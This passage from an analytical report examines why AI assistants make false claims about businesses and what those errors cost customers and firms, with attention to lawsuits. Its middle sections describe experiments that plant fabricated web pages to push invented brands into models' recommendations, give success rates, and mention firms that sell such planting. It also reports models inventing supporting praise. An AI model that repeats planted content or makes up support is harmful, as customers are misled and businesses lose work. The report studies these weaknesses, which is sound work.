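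Some claims may also be in the "no source" group by mistake. When the researchers tested the links to the search results that ChatGPT cited, they could not check about 10% of them, for example because the site blocked automated visitors. If they could not read a page, they could not find the claim in it.

### Pages that are wrong, old or copied

A claim can have a source and still be false. Profound's *Where do inaccurate AI claims come from?* examines more than 158,000 claims from the company's monitoring product, which checks what assistants write about a brand against the brand's records. Between 4.3% and 6.8% of the claims were inaccurate, depending on the assistant. These rates exclude undecided claims, so the closest comparison in Empirank's audit is 3.1% (24 of 773).

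Prices and billing made up 12% of the claims but 24% of the inaccurate ones, so their error rate was twice the average. Profound suggests this is because prices change often and old ones stay online, which is plausible. A brand's own website can also be out of date. Profound found that 54% of brands had at least one inaccurate claim that cited their own website, slightly more than the 51% with one that cited an outside publication.

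Profound's study is weaker evidence about causes than its title implies. Profound grouped errors by the page the answer cited, but does not report checking whether the page contained the error. If an assistant misreads a correct price list on a brand's website and cites it, Profound attributes the error to the website. Profound advises brands to keep monitoring for these errors, and sells the tool that finds them.

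In tests for Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment*, assistants wrote 67 times that the agency had high turnover among its account managers. Seer traced the claim to a single 2018 review that several business directories had copied, and thinks the models treated the copies as independent confirmation. When Seer published its actual staff retention rate, 79.2%, Perplexity cited the figure the same day, but the citations had disappeared by February.

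The agency presents the claim as false, but the 79.2% retention rate means that about one person in five left, and it covers the whole staff, not just account managers. "High turnover" might be fair. The case still shows how one old opinion can look like a consensus, and small firms with few reviews are presumably more at risk of this than large ones.

### The wrong business, or a guess from its name

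LLM Listed's press release *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) reports on what four assistants wrote about 250 companies. It also found that local businesses were four times as likely as national brands to be "materially misunderstood". The press release does not define that phrase or give the number of local businesses, and it announces a service for fixing such errors. It is believable that assistants misunderstand local businesses more often, since many share names like Harrowgill Electrical and few have much written about them.

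Empirank removed most mix-ups between businesses when it dropped the nine recommendations it could not match to a single business. The 24 errors could still include a partial mix-up, such as the right firm listed with the opening hours of another business with the same name.

Models can also attach one company's property to another without confusing their names. MediaPost's *AI found crediting brand trademarks to rivals* reports that in an audit by the firm Aimclear, Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited a consumer brand's trademarks to four competitors, and did so again in tests on three days in May 2026. Aimclear traced some of the brand's problems to material the brand had published and others to the models themselves. An error can therefore recur without coming from a web page, because what a model learned in training also stays the same from day to day.

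When a model has neither a page about a business nor a memory of it, it can base a description on the name alone. For *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026), the marketing agency Fractl asked a model to complete the phrase "SignWell offers". The model answered that SignWell, a real company, offers electronic signature software. It gave the same answer for SignMos, a name Fractl had made up. Fractl repeated the comparison with invented twins for 113 companies and found that a name's spelling helped link it with the right line of business, but that being a real company had about five times as much effect.

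Guesses of this kind are often correct. A model's claim that Harrowgill Electrical rewires houses is probably true even if the model has never read the firm's website, though a checker may have to label it unsupported. The same habit produces false claims about details that vary more between electricians, such as weekend hours or NICEIC approval.

### The paperweight company that did not exist

Researchers can establish a cause more firmly by planting a falsehood and tracking where it turns up. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented Xarumei, a luxury paperweight maker, and gave it a website. He works for Ahrefs, which sells search-optimization and AI-monitoring software. He asked eight AI products 56 questions, most of them about events that had never happened, such as a celebrity endorsement or a defective batch of paperweights.

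With only the company's website online, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the questions properly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, often because it mistook Xarumei for the phone maker Xiaomi. Microsoft's Copilot accepted false premises and invented reasons why the paperweights were popular. Claude never used the website and kept replying that the brand did not exist.

Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ that denied the rumours, and published three made-up stories elsewhere that contradicted it and each other. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted details in 37% to 39% of their answers, or about 21 of 56. The two ChatGPT versions did so in under 7%, or at most three answers each, and cited the official FAQ in 84%. Gemini's earlier answers had expressed doubt that the company existed, but its new ones named the founder and placed the workshop in Portland, Oregon.

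According to PPC Land, Roger Montti published a rebuttal in Search Engine Journal on 28 December 2025, titled *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argued that Xarumei had no history, reviews or links from other sites, so a model had no reason to treat its website as more official than the other three accounts. The official page also withheld details such as the location and staff numbers, which the planted accounts supplied. Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading, such as one that asked for the defect rate of the company's glass paperweights. Montti thought the experiment showed that models favour pages because they answer the question, not because they are false.

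His point about the questions does the most to undermine the percentages. A customer who asks for the best electrician in Leeds assumes nothing false, so a rate from mostly leading questions is weak evidence of that customer's risk. He goes too far when he claims that the test contained no truth or lies, because a claim about a Portland workshop that does not exist is false whichever website makes it. He also defends Perplexity for assuming that the user had misspelled Xiaomi. That would have been reasonable if Perplexity had presented it as a guess, but Makosiewicz reports that it insisted Xarumei made smartphones.

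Montti's objection about history applies less to small local firms than to famous brands. An electrician with a one-page website and two reviews is more like Xarumei than Levi's, one of Montti's examples of a brand with a long record. If such a firm doesn't publish its opening hours, the only online source for them may be a stranger's guess in a forum.

### A fabricated company among five real ones

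Fractl ran a more controlled test on nine models. It gave each model six search results, five about real competitors and one about a target company, and asked for recommendations. The target was either a small real company or one Fractl had just invented. Across 6,048 runs, the agency varied the target's position in the results, how strongly its page praised it, and the wording that introduced the results.

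With wording that simply invited the models to use the results, they fell into three groups:

| Models | Runs that recommended the invented company |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss, GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% to 100% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% to 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% |

In the other 69% of runs, Claude Fable 5 left the company out of its list and explained why. ConsumerAffairs reported that this model "consistently" identified the company as unverifiable, which overstates the result, since the model recommended the company nearly a third of the time.

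The result for Claude Haiku is especially informative because Fractl had also asked that model directly about 12 invented companies, and in 48 tries it never claimed to recognize one. So it recommended an invented company because a page about the company was among the search results, not because it mistook the name for a familiar one.

The models added few companies that were not in the search results, averaging between 0.02 and 0.70 per answer. When the page about a small real company was missing, the best model mentioned that company in only 17 of 48 runs. This suggests that when search-based recommendations name the wrong companies, the errors come largely from the pages. But Fractl supplied the results itself, and in a live assistant, the model's memory can affect the answer earlier, when it writes its search query. PPC Land mentions research in which brands that ChatGPT wrote into its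 own query reached the final answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that only appeared in the search results.

Under a stricter instruction to recommend only providers they were confident existed, eight of the nine models listed the invented company in 0% to 4% of runs, while gpt-oss still listed it in 78%. Some of the older models also recommended real small companies less often under this instruction, but the newest ones still recommended them at least 96% of the time. Fractl has published its data and discloses that it sells tools based on this research.

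### Search agents and manipulated pages

Two academic papers from June 2026 tested more models and subjects. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 44 questions that called for a recommendation about health, finance, law or consumer technology. The models could search repeatedly, but a program between them and the search engine replaced up to three of the ten results with fabricated pages promoting a chosen product or service. Each model faced every question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model. An AI judge decided whether the final answer endorsed the promoted product.

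Endorsement rates in the manipulated cases averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Text hidden from human readers almost never worked, while sources that looked independent and agreed with each other worked much better. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 39% with one such source to 77% with three, but repeating a single source made little difference. This fits Seer's theory about its old review, because copies in several directories look like several sources.

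An answer could also pick up false material without recommending the product. With the most effective kind of manipulation, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved substantially towards the promoter's claims. Counting recommendations misses these answers, but auditing individual claims, as Empirank did, might catch them.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected ten real search results for each of 225 products and services. In the top three results, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. The 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. No invented brand appeared in 275 checks with unaltered pages.

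Models did badly on local businesses in this test, with an average rate of 81.7% for restaurants and 60.6% for local services, compared with 22.8% for phones and computers. They resisted better in categories where, without search results, they tended to name the same real brands as each other. Luo and Chen conclude that knowledge of real brands protects a model, and models probably know little about the restaurants of one city. Their main test was in Chinese and asked about local businesses in Shenzhen, but the categories came in the same order in a smaller English test that included San Francisco restaurants.

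Models that accepted the invented brand often made up support for it. Two of them described an invented screen protector as often recommended in technical forums, although no altered page contained that claim. One answer can therefore include both a false name taken from the page and praise that the model made up.

### Why these rates do not measure everyday risk

Four models appear in both papers, and their results are very different:

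| Model | Recommended an invented brand (Luo and Chen) | Endorsed a promoted product (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant of all 12 models in one study and the most vulnerable of all 13 in the other. The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Luo and Chen altered ordinary pages, which left little for a model to find suspicious. Chen and colleagues added new promotional pages, which Claude often flagged as possibly coordinated, and they let models search again. Each study's rates cover only one kind of false page, so they can't serve as a general score for how easily a model is misled.

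Instructions to be sceptical had equally mixed effects. They nearly eliminated the invented company in Fractl's test and cut endorsements by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three models Chen and colleagues tested them on. But they raised the average rate by 10.5 points in Luo and Chen's test. One likely reason is that Fractl required models to be confident that a company existed, whereas Luo and Chen asked them to look for agreement between sources, and three altered pages agreed with each other.

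More fundamentally, all these experiments gave the model the false page. They measured how often a model repeats a falsehood after reading it, but the everyday risk also depends on how often searches return such pages. Suppose a model accepts half of the planted pages it reads. If one local search in 200 returns a planted page, planting affects one answer in 400. If one search in ten does, it affects one in 20. None of the experiments measured how often searches return planted pages, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a prediction of real attack rates.

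Some firms plant such pages for money. Luo and Chen cite a Chinese state television programme of 15 March 2026 that exposed firms selling this service. They also found that the top search result for their product questions came from a forum, blog platform or similar site, where almost anyone can post, in 52.4% of cases. This suggests there are many opportunities to plant pages, but it doesn't show how many planted pages exist.

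The experiments therefore show that a false page can cause a false recommendation, but not that planted pages caused any of Empirank's 24 errors. Empirank's method excluded invented companies. A planted detail about a real firm could have caused an error, but an honest directory entry that nobody has updated since Harrowgill's approval lapsed would lead a model to write the same sentence.

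## What wrong claims do to customers and businesses

An incorrect claim about a business does harm only if a customer reads it, believes it and acts differently as a result. Surveys give some idea of how readily people believe AI answers, and web-traffic records show what they do after a recommendation. A few lawsuits describe the whole sequence, but each covers only one company or person.

### How many people check

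In April 2026, Yelp published a survey on trust in AI search that it had commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. MediaPost's *Yelp Survey Finds Most Use AI Search, Few Trust It* reports that the firm questioned 2,202 US adults between 26 and 28 February. About 65% had used AI search in the previous six months, but only 15% trusted it "a lot". Localogy's *Yelp Quantifies AI's Trust Gap* (2026) adds that 63% said they double-check the results against other trusted sources, such as news or review sites.

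Yelp licenses its reviews to OpenAI, so it benefits if people want to see reviews in AI answers. According to Near Media's *Local AI Trust, CTRs Up, Commodity Content, Agentic Search Vision*, the survey also showed respondents two mock-up answers to local questions. One was plain text without citations, and the other had reviews and booking buttons. Respondents preferred the second, but it differed from the first in several ways, so their choice doesn't show how much the reviews mattered.

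With a sample this large, chance could move the 63% by only about two points either way. A bigger problem is that people described their own habits, and someone who checks one answer in ten could honestly say yes. Seer Interactive's *How LLMs Amplify Brand Misconceptions & How to Address Them With GEO* provides a small piece of evidence. All the users in the agency's own study said they checked AI answers for accuracy, but often this meant a gut check, and only some visited another site.

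A second survey, Yext's *Consumer Search Behaviors Report* (2026), found an even higher figure. Of the 1,120 US adults questioned in March, over 93% take some step to verify an AI answer before acting on it. These steps include searching Google or Bing (53%), visiting the business's website (49%) and opening the sources the AI cited (42%). Only 5% go straight from the answer to a purchase. But many people visit an electrician's website to find the phone number, not to check a claim, so 93% probably overstates how many are looking for errors.

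Yext, which sells software for managing business listings, concluded that AI recommendations have earned "genuine consumer confidence". Yelp's survey, taken weeks earlier, supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The findings may be compatible, since a person can trust AI search moderately, trust it more than last year and still look things up.

Customers' checking also protects a business less than these figures suggest, because people mostly check the firm they are about to hire. If a model wrongly writes that Harrowgill Electrical is closed at weekends, someone whose lights fail on a Saturday will probably call the next firm on the list and have no reason to visit Harrowgill's website.

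### What people do after a recommendation

The best-known evidence on how people respond to ChatGPT's recommendations comes from Similarweb, which sells web-traffic data and tools for tracking AI visibility. *Being Recommended in AI Makes Users 2.5x More Likely to Visit*, by Similarweb's director of product marketing, covers thousands of people who asked ChatGPT about finance, travel or beauty and received a brand recommendation. Over the next seven days, they were 2.5 times as likely to visit the recommended brand as a direct competitor, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT recommendations drive more brand website visits*, which adds that the study covered desktop users in the United States.

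Similarweb left out anyone who had visited the brand's site in the previous four weeks or named the brand in the prompt. This removes the most obvious source of error, that ChatGPT might be repeating a name the user already had in mind. Similarweb also found that when ChatGPT recommended the competitor instead, the competitor got the visits.

Even so, the recommendation may not have caused all the difference. Someone who asks for a credit card without foreign fees will probably be told about a bank known for such cards, and might well have found it anyway. Nobody assigned ChatGPT's recommendations at random. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro praised the study as nearly a replica of how advertisers once measured billboards, but an advertiser can choose which towns get billboards. An experiment that left a brand out of half the answers would give a much better estimate of the recommendation's effect.

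The ratio also doesn't show what share of people visited either brand, or whether those visits led to sales. It would be 2.5 if 5% of people visited the recommended brand and 2% visited the competitor, and also if the figures were 0.5% and 0.2%. None of the three industries is much like local trades, where a customer may phone without opening a website.

About 56% of the visits that followed a recommendation came through a search engine, compared with around 40% of ordinary visits. A person who searches for "Harrowgill Electrical" will probably see its hours and phone number in Google's panel before reaching its site, and may notice if the model got them wrong. The business can't easily trace such a visit to the recommendation, because its records list the visitor as coming from Google. It also has no record of people who read a false claim and stayed away.

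### Risky shops

Some errors make customers lose money rather than time. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test that a company called Podqi published in November. Podqi asked three assistants about some 151 brands, with questions such as which websites are best for buying the brand and whether it has regional sites. It counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold knockoffs.

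| Assistant | Answers showing a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. If the 57% held for ChatGPT, about one in 22 of its answers would have recommended a risky site. The true figure is probably a bit lower, since ChatGPT gave warnings more often than the other two.

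Small brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites produced more risky answers than other questions did. This may be because many small brands have no regional website, so the only pages that fit the question are imitations. Podqi's questions all asked where to shop, so its rates are a poor guide to how often such sites appear in ordinary conversations. Podqi also did not test local services.

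Of Yext's respondents, 42% said they click through to the source, but this is little help against a site built to look like the real one. Landymore quotes Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advising shoppers to verify a site before entering personal or card details.

### Which errors change a decision

Empirank found high-severity errors for five businesses. It says errors about a business's location, availability, credentials, services or branches are the most likely to affect customers. The list is sensible, but the damage also depends on when the customer discovers the mistake. The examples below are invented.

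| False claim about Harrowgill | What the customer may do | When the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| It covers a village that it doesn't serve | Make a wasted call | During the call |
| It fits car chargers, though it doesn't | Make a wasted call | During the call |
| It is closed at weekends, though it isn't | Hire another firm | Probably never |
| It holds NICEIC approval, though it doesn't | Hire Harrowgill for work that needs an approved firm | Perhaps after a fault, perhaps never |
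| It has traded since 1998, when the year was 2001 | Nothing different | It hardly matters |

The first two errors waste a few minutes of everyone's time. The false approval is more serious because customers can't judge wiring by looking at it, which is why approval schemes exist. The firm gains from that error, while the customer bears the risk. Harrowgill loses the job because of the false weekend closure, though the customer is fine.

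The harm an error does also depends on the trade. A wrong street address could leave a café without customers but would hardly affect an electrician, who drives to the customer.

Empirank's list doesn't include accusations, such as a claim that a firm cheats its customers. Its audit was unlikely to find any, because a model that had picked up such a claim about a firm would probably recommend another. Yet false accusations are the errors that have led businesses to go to court.

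### Attempts at correction

According to PPC Land, Empirank recommends that agencies first check a client's name, address, phone number, hours, service areas and branches. They should then make sure that the client's website and main outside profiles agree about its services, credentials and awards. Throughout, agencies should prioritize serious errors. Once they have had the sources corrected, they should run the same prompts again.

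Empirank has not tested whether this works. The order is a little odd given the audit's results, since Empirank confirmed nearly every identity claim and very few of the credentials. It makes more sense for customers, because accurate credentials don't help them if the phone number doesn't work.

Seer Interactive tried to correct the claim that turnover was high among its account managers, which it had traced to one widely copied review. Seer reports that pages carrying the review appeared as sources in 38% of 1,152 answers about the agency. To explain this reach, it notes that the review was its only one on three of the five review sites involved, and that in 23 years it had never asked clients for public reviews.

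To counter the turnover claim, Seer published its own staff retention figure and began thinking about newer reviews. But assistants were already linking to Seer's website an average of nearly three times per answer, and they repeated the claim anyway. A new page on the subject might still help if none of the old ones had addressed it. Seer counted the claim 67 times in the three months before the correction but gives no matching count from afterwards, so it is unclear whether the claim became less common.

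A business that ChatGPT misdescribes can correct its website, let OpenAI's crawler read it, and update its Yelp and Google listings. None of this guarantees that ChatGPT will use the corrected information. According to PPC Land, OpenAI has also sold ads in ChatGPT to any US business through a self-service tool since 5 May 2026. An ad would let Harrowgill show customers its own wording, but buying one would not get a false sentence removed from ChatGPT's answers.

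### Wolf River Electric's suit against Google

The clearest account of a business losing customers over an AI answer concerns Google, not OpenAI. Wolf River Electric is a solar company in Minnesota with about 200 employees. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), served in March 2025, alleges that around 2 September 2024 its staff discovered AI-generated text at the top of Google's search results saying that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

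The answer cited four pages. Wolf River says two of them, an attorney general's announcement and a local news report about it, concerned a real lawsuit against other solar firms and never mentioned Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden solar fees and a customer review. Wolf River denies that the newspaper article reported any lawsuit against it, but not that the article mentioned the company. So Google's model may have merged one page about Wolf River with two about a lawsuit.

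The answers also changed with the wording of the search. One dated the lawsuit to April 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third listed Wolf River among firms whose cases had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. Deccan Herald reports that the company's executives tried and failed to fix the text with Google's own tools before they sued.

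The losses listed in the complaint include a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled in March 2025 after reading the claims on Google, and a $147,400 solar project and a lighting job worth about $26,600, both of which a nonprofit withdrew from. The nonprofit mentioned several lawsuits "in the last year" involving the attorney general's office. Its statement sounds very much like the AI answers, but Wolf River still has to show that it came from them.

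These three contracts add up to about $324,000, and the profit on them would be smaller. Wolf River has asked for far more. It estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and, by June 2025, its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, though no court has tested those estimates.

So far, the case has been about which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026; Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed anyone.

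### What a business has to prove

Defamation law differs between American states, but the basic requirements are similar. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling on a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, Adams (2026) lists five: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. Minnesota's law may differ in detail.

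A defamation suit requires a statement that damages the plaintiff's reputation, which rules out most of the errors that an audit like Empirank's would find. A firm can lose a job because of wrong opening hours, but the error doesn't damage its reputation. A false credential makes the firm look better, so the firm has nothing to sue over. The customer who relied on the credential can't sue for defamation either, because the statement wasn't about the customer.

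Publication is harder to prove for an AI answer than for a newspaper article, because each user may see different text and nobody else has a copy. Wolf River has customers who told it what they had read. Starbuck relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not credibly rely on an AI he accused of constant falsehood. Judge Adams allowed him to rely on that number at this early stage, when a claim only has to be possible, but Starbuck may struggle to prove it later.

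The plaintiff must also prove fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under Tennessee law, which Google wanted the Delaware court to apply, negligence can be enough in other cases. The Volokh Conspiracy describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of specific losses.

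A written complaint is important because it is hard to prove what a company knew about a sentence no employee wrote. Starbuck says he notified Google's legal department twice before the statements he is suing over appeared. Adams accepted that those letters might show that the people responsible knew about the falsehoods and did nothing. A firm in Wolf River's position would therefore do well to save the answer, quote it in a dated letter and record what appears afterwards.

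Warnings that an AI can make mistakes have helped the companies so far. In Georgia, the radio host Mark Walters lost his suit against OpenAI in 2025, partly because the evidence showed that ChatGPT had displayed such warnings to the person who received the false answer. A month before the Starbuck ruling, the law firm Benesch wrote in *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) that early suits were struggling, especially where there were disclaimers or no proof of harm. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google, and she declined to rule on Google's disclaimer until there is evidence of what users saw. Starbuck can continue, but the ruling does not make Google liable. The court also did not have to decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion.

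A German court has held Google liable for false statements in its AI summaries, Bonk (2026) reported on 10 June in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. The summaries had falsely connected two Munich publishing companies with fraudulent schemes, and Google did not correct the text after the publishers sent a formal demand, according to ASIS International (2026). On 12 June Google announced that it would appeal, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*.
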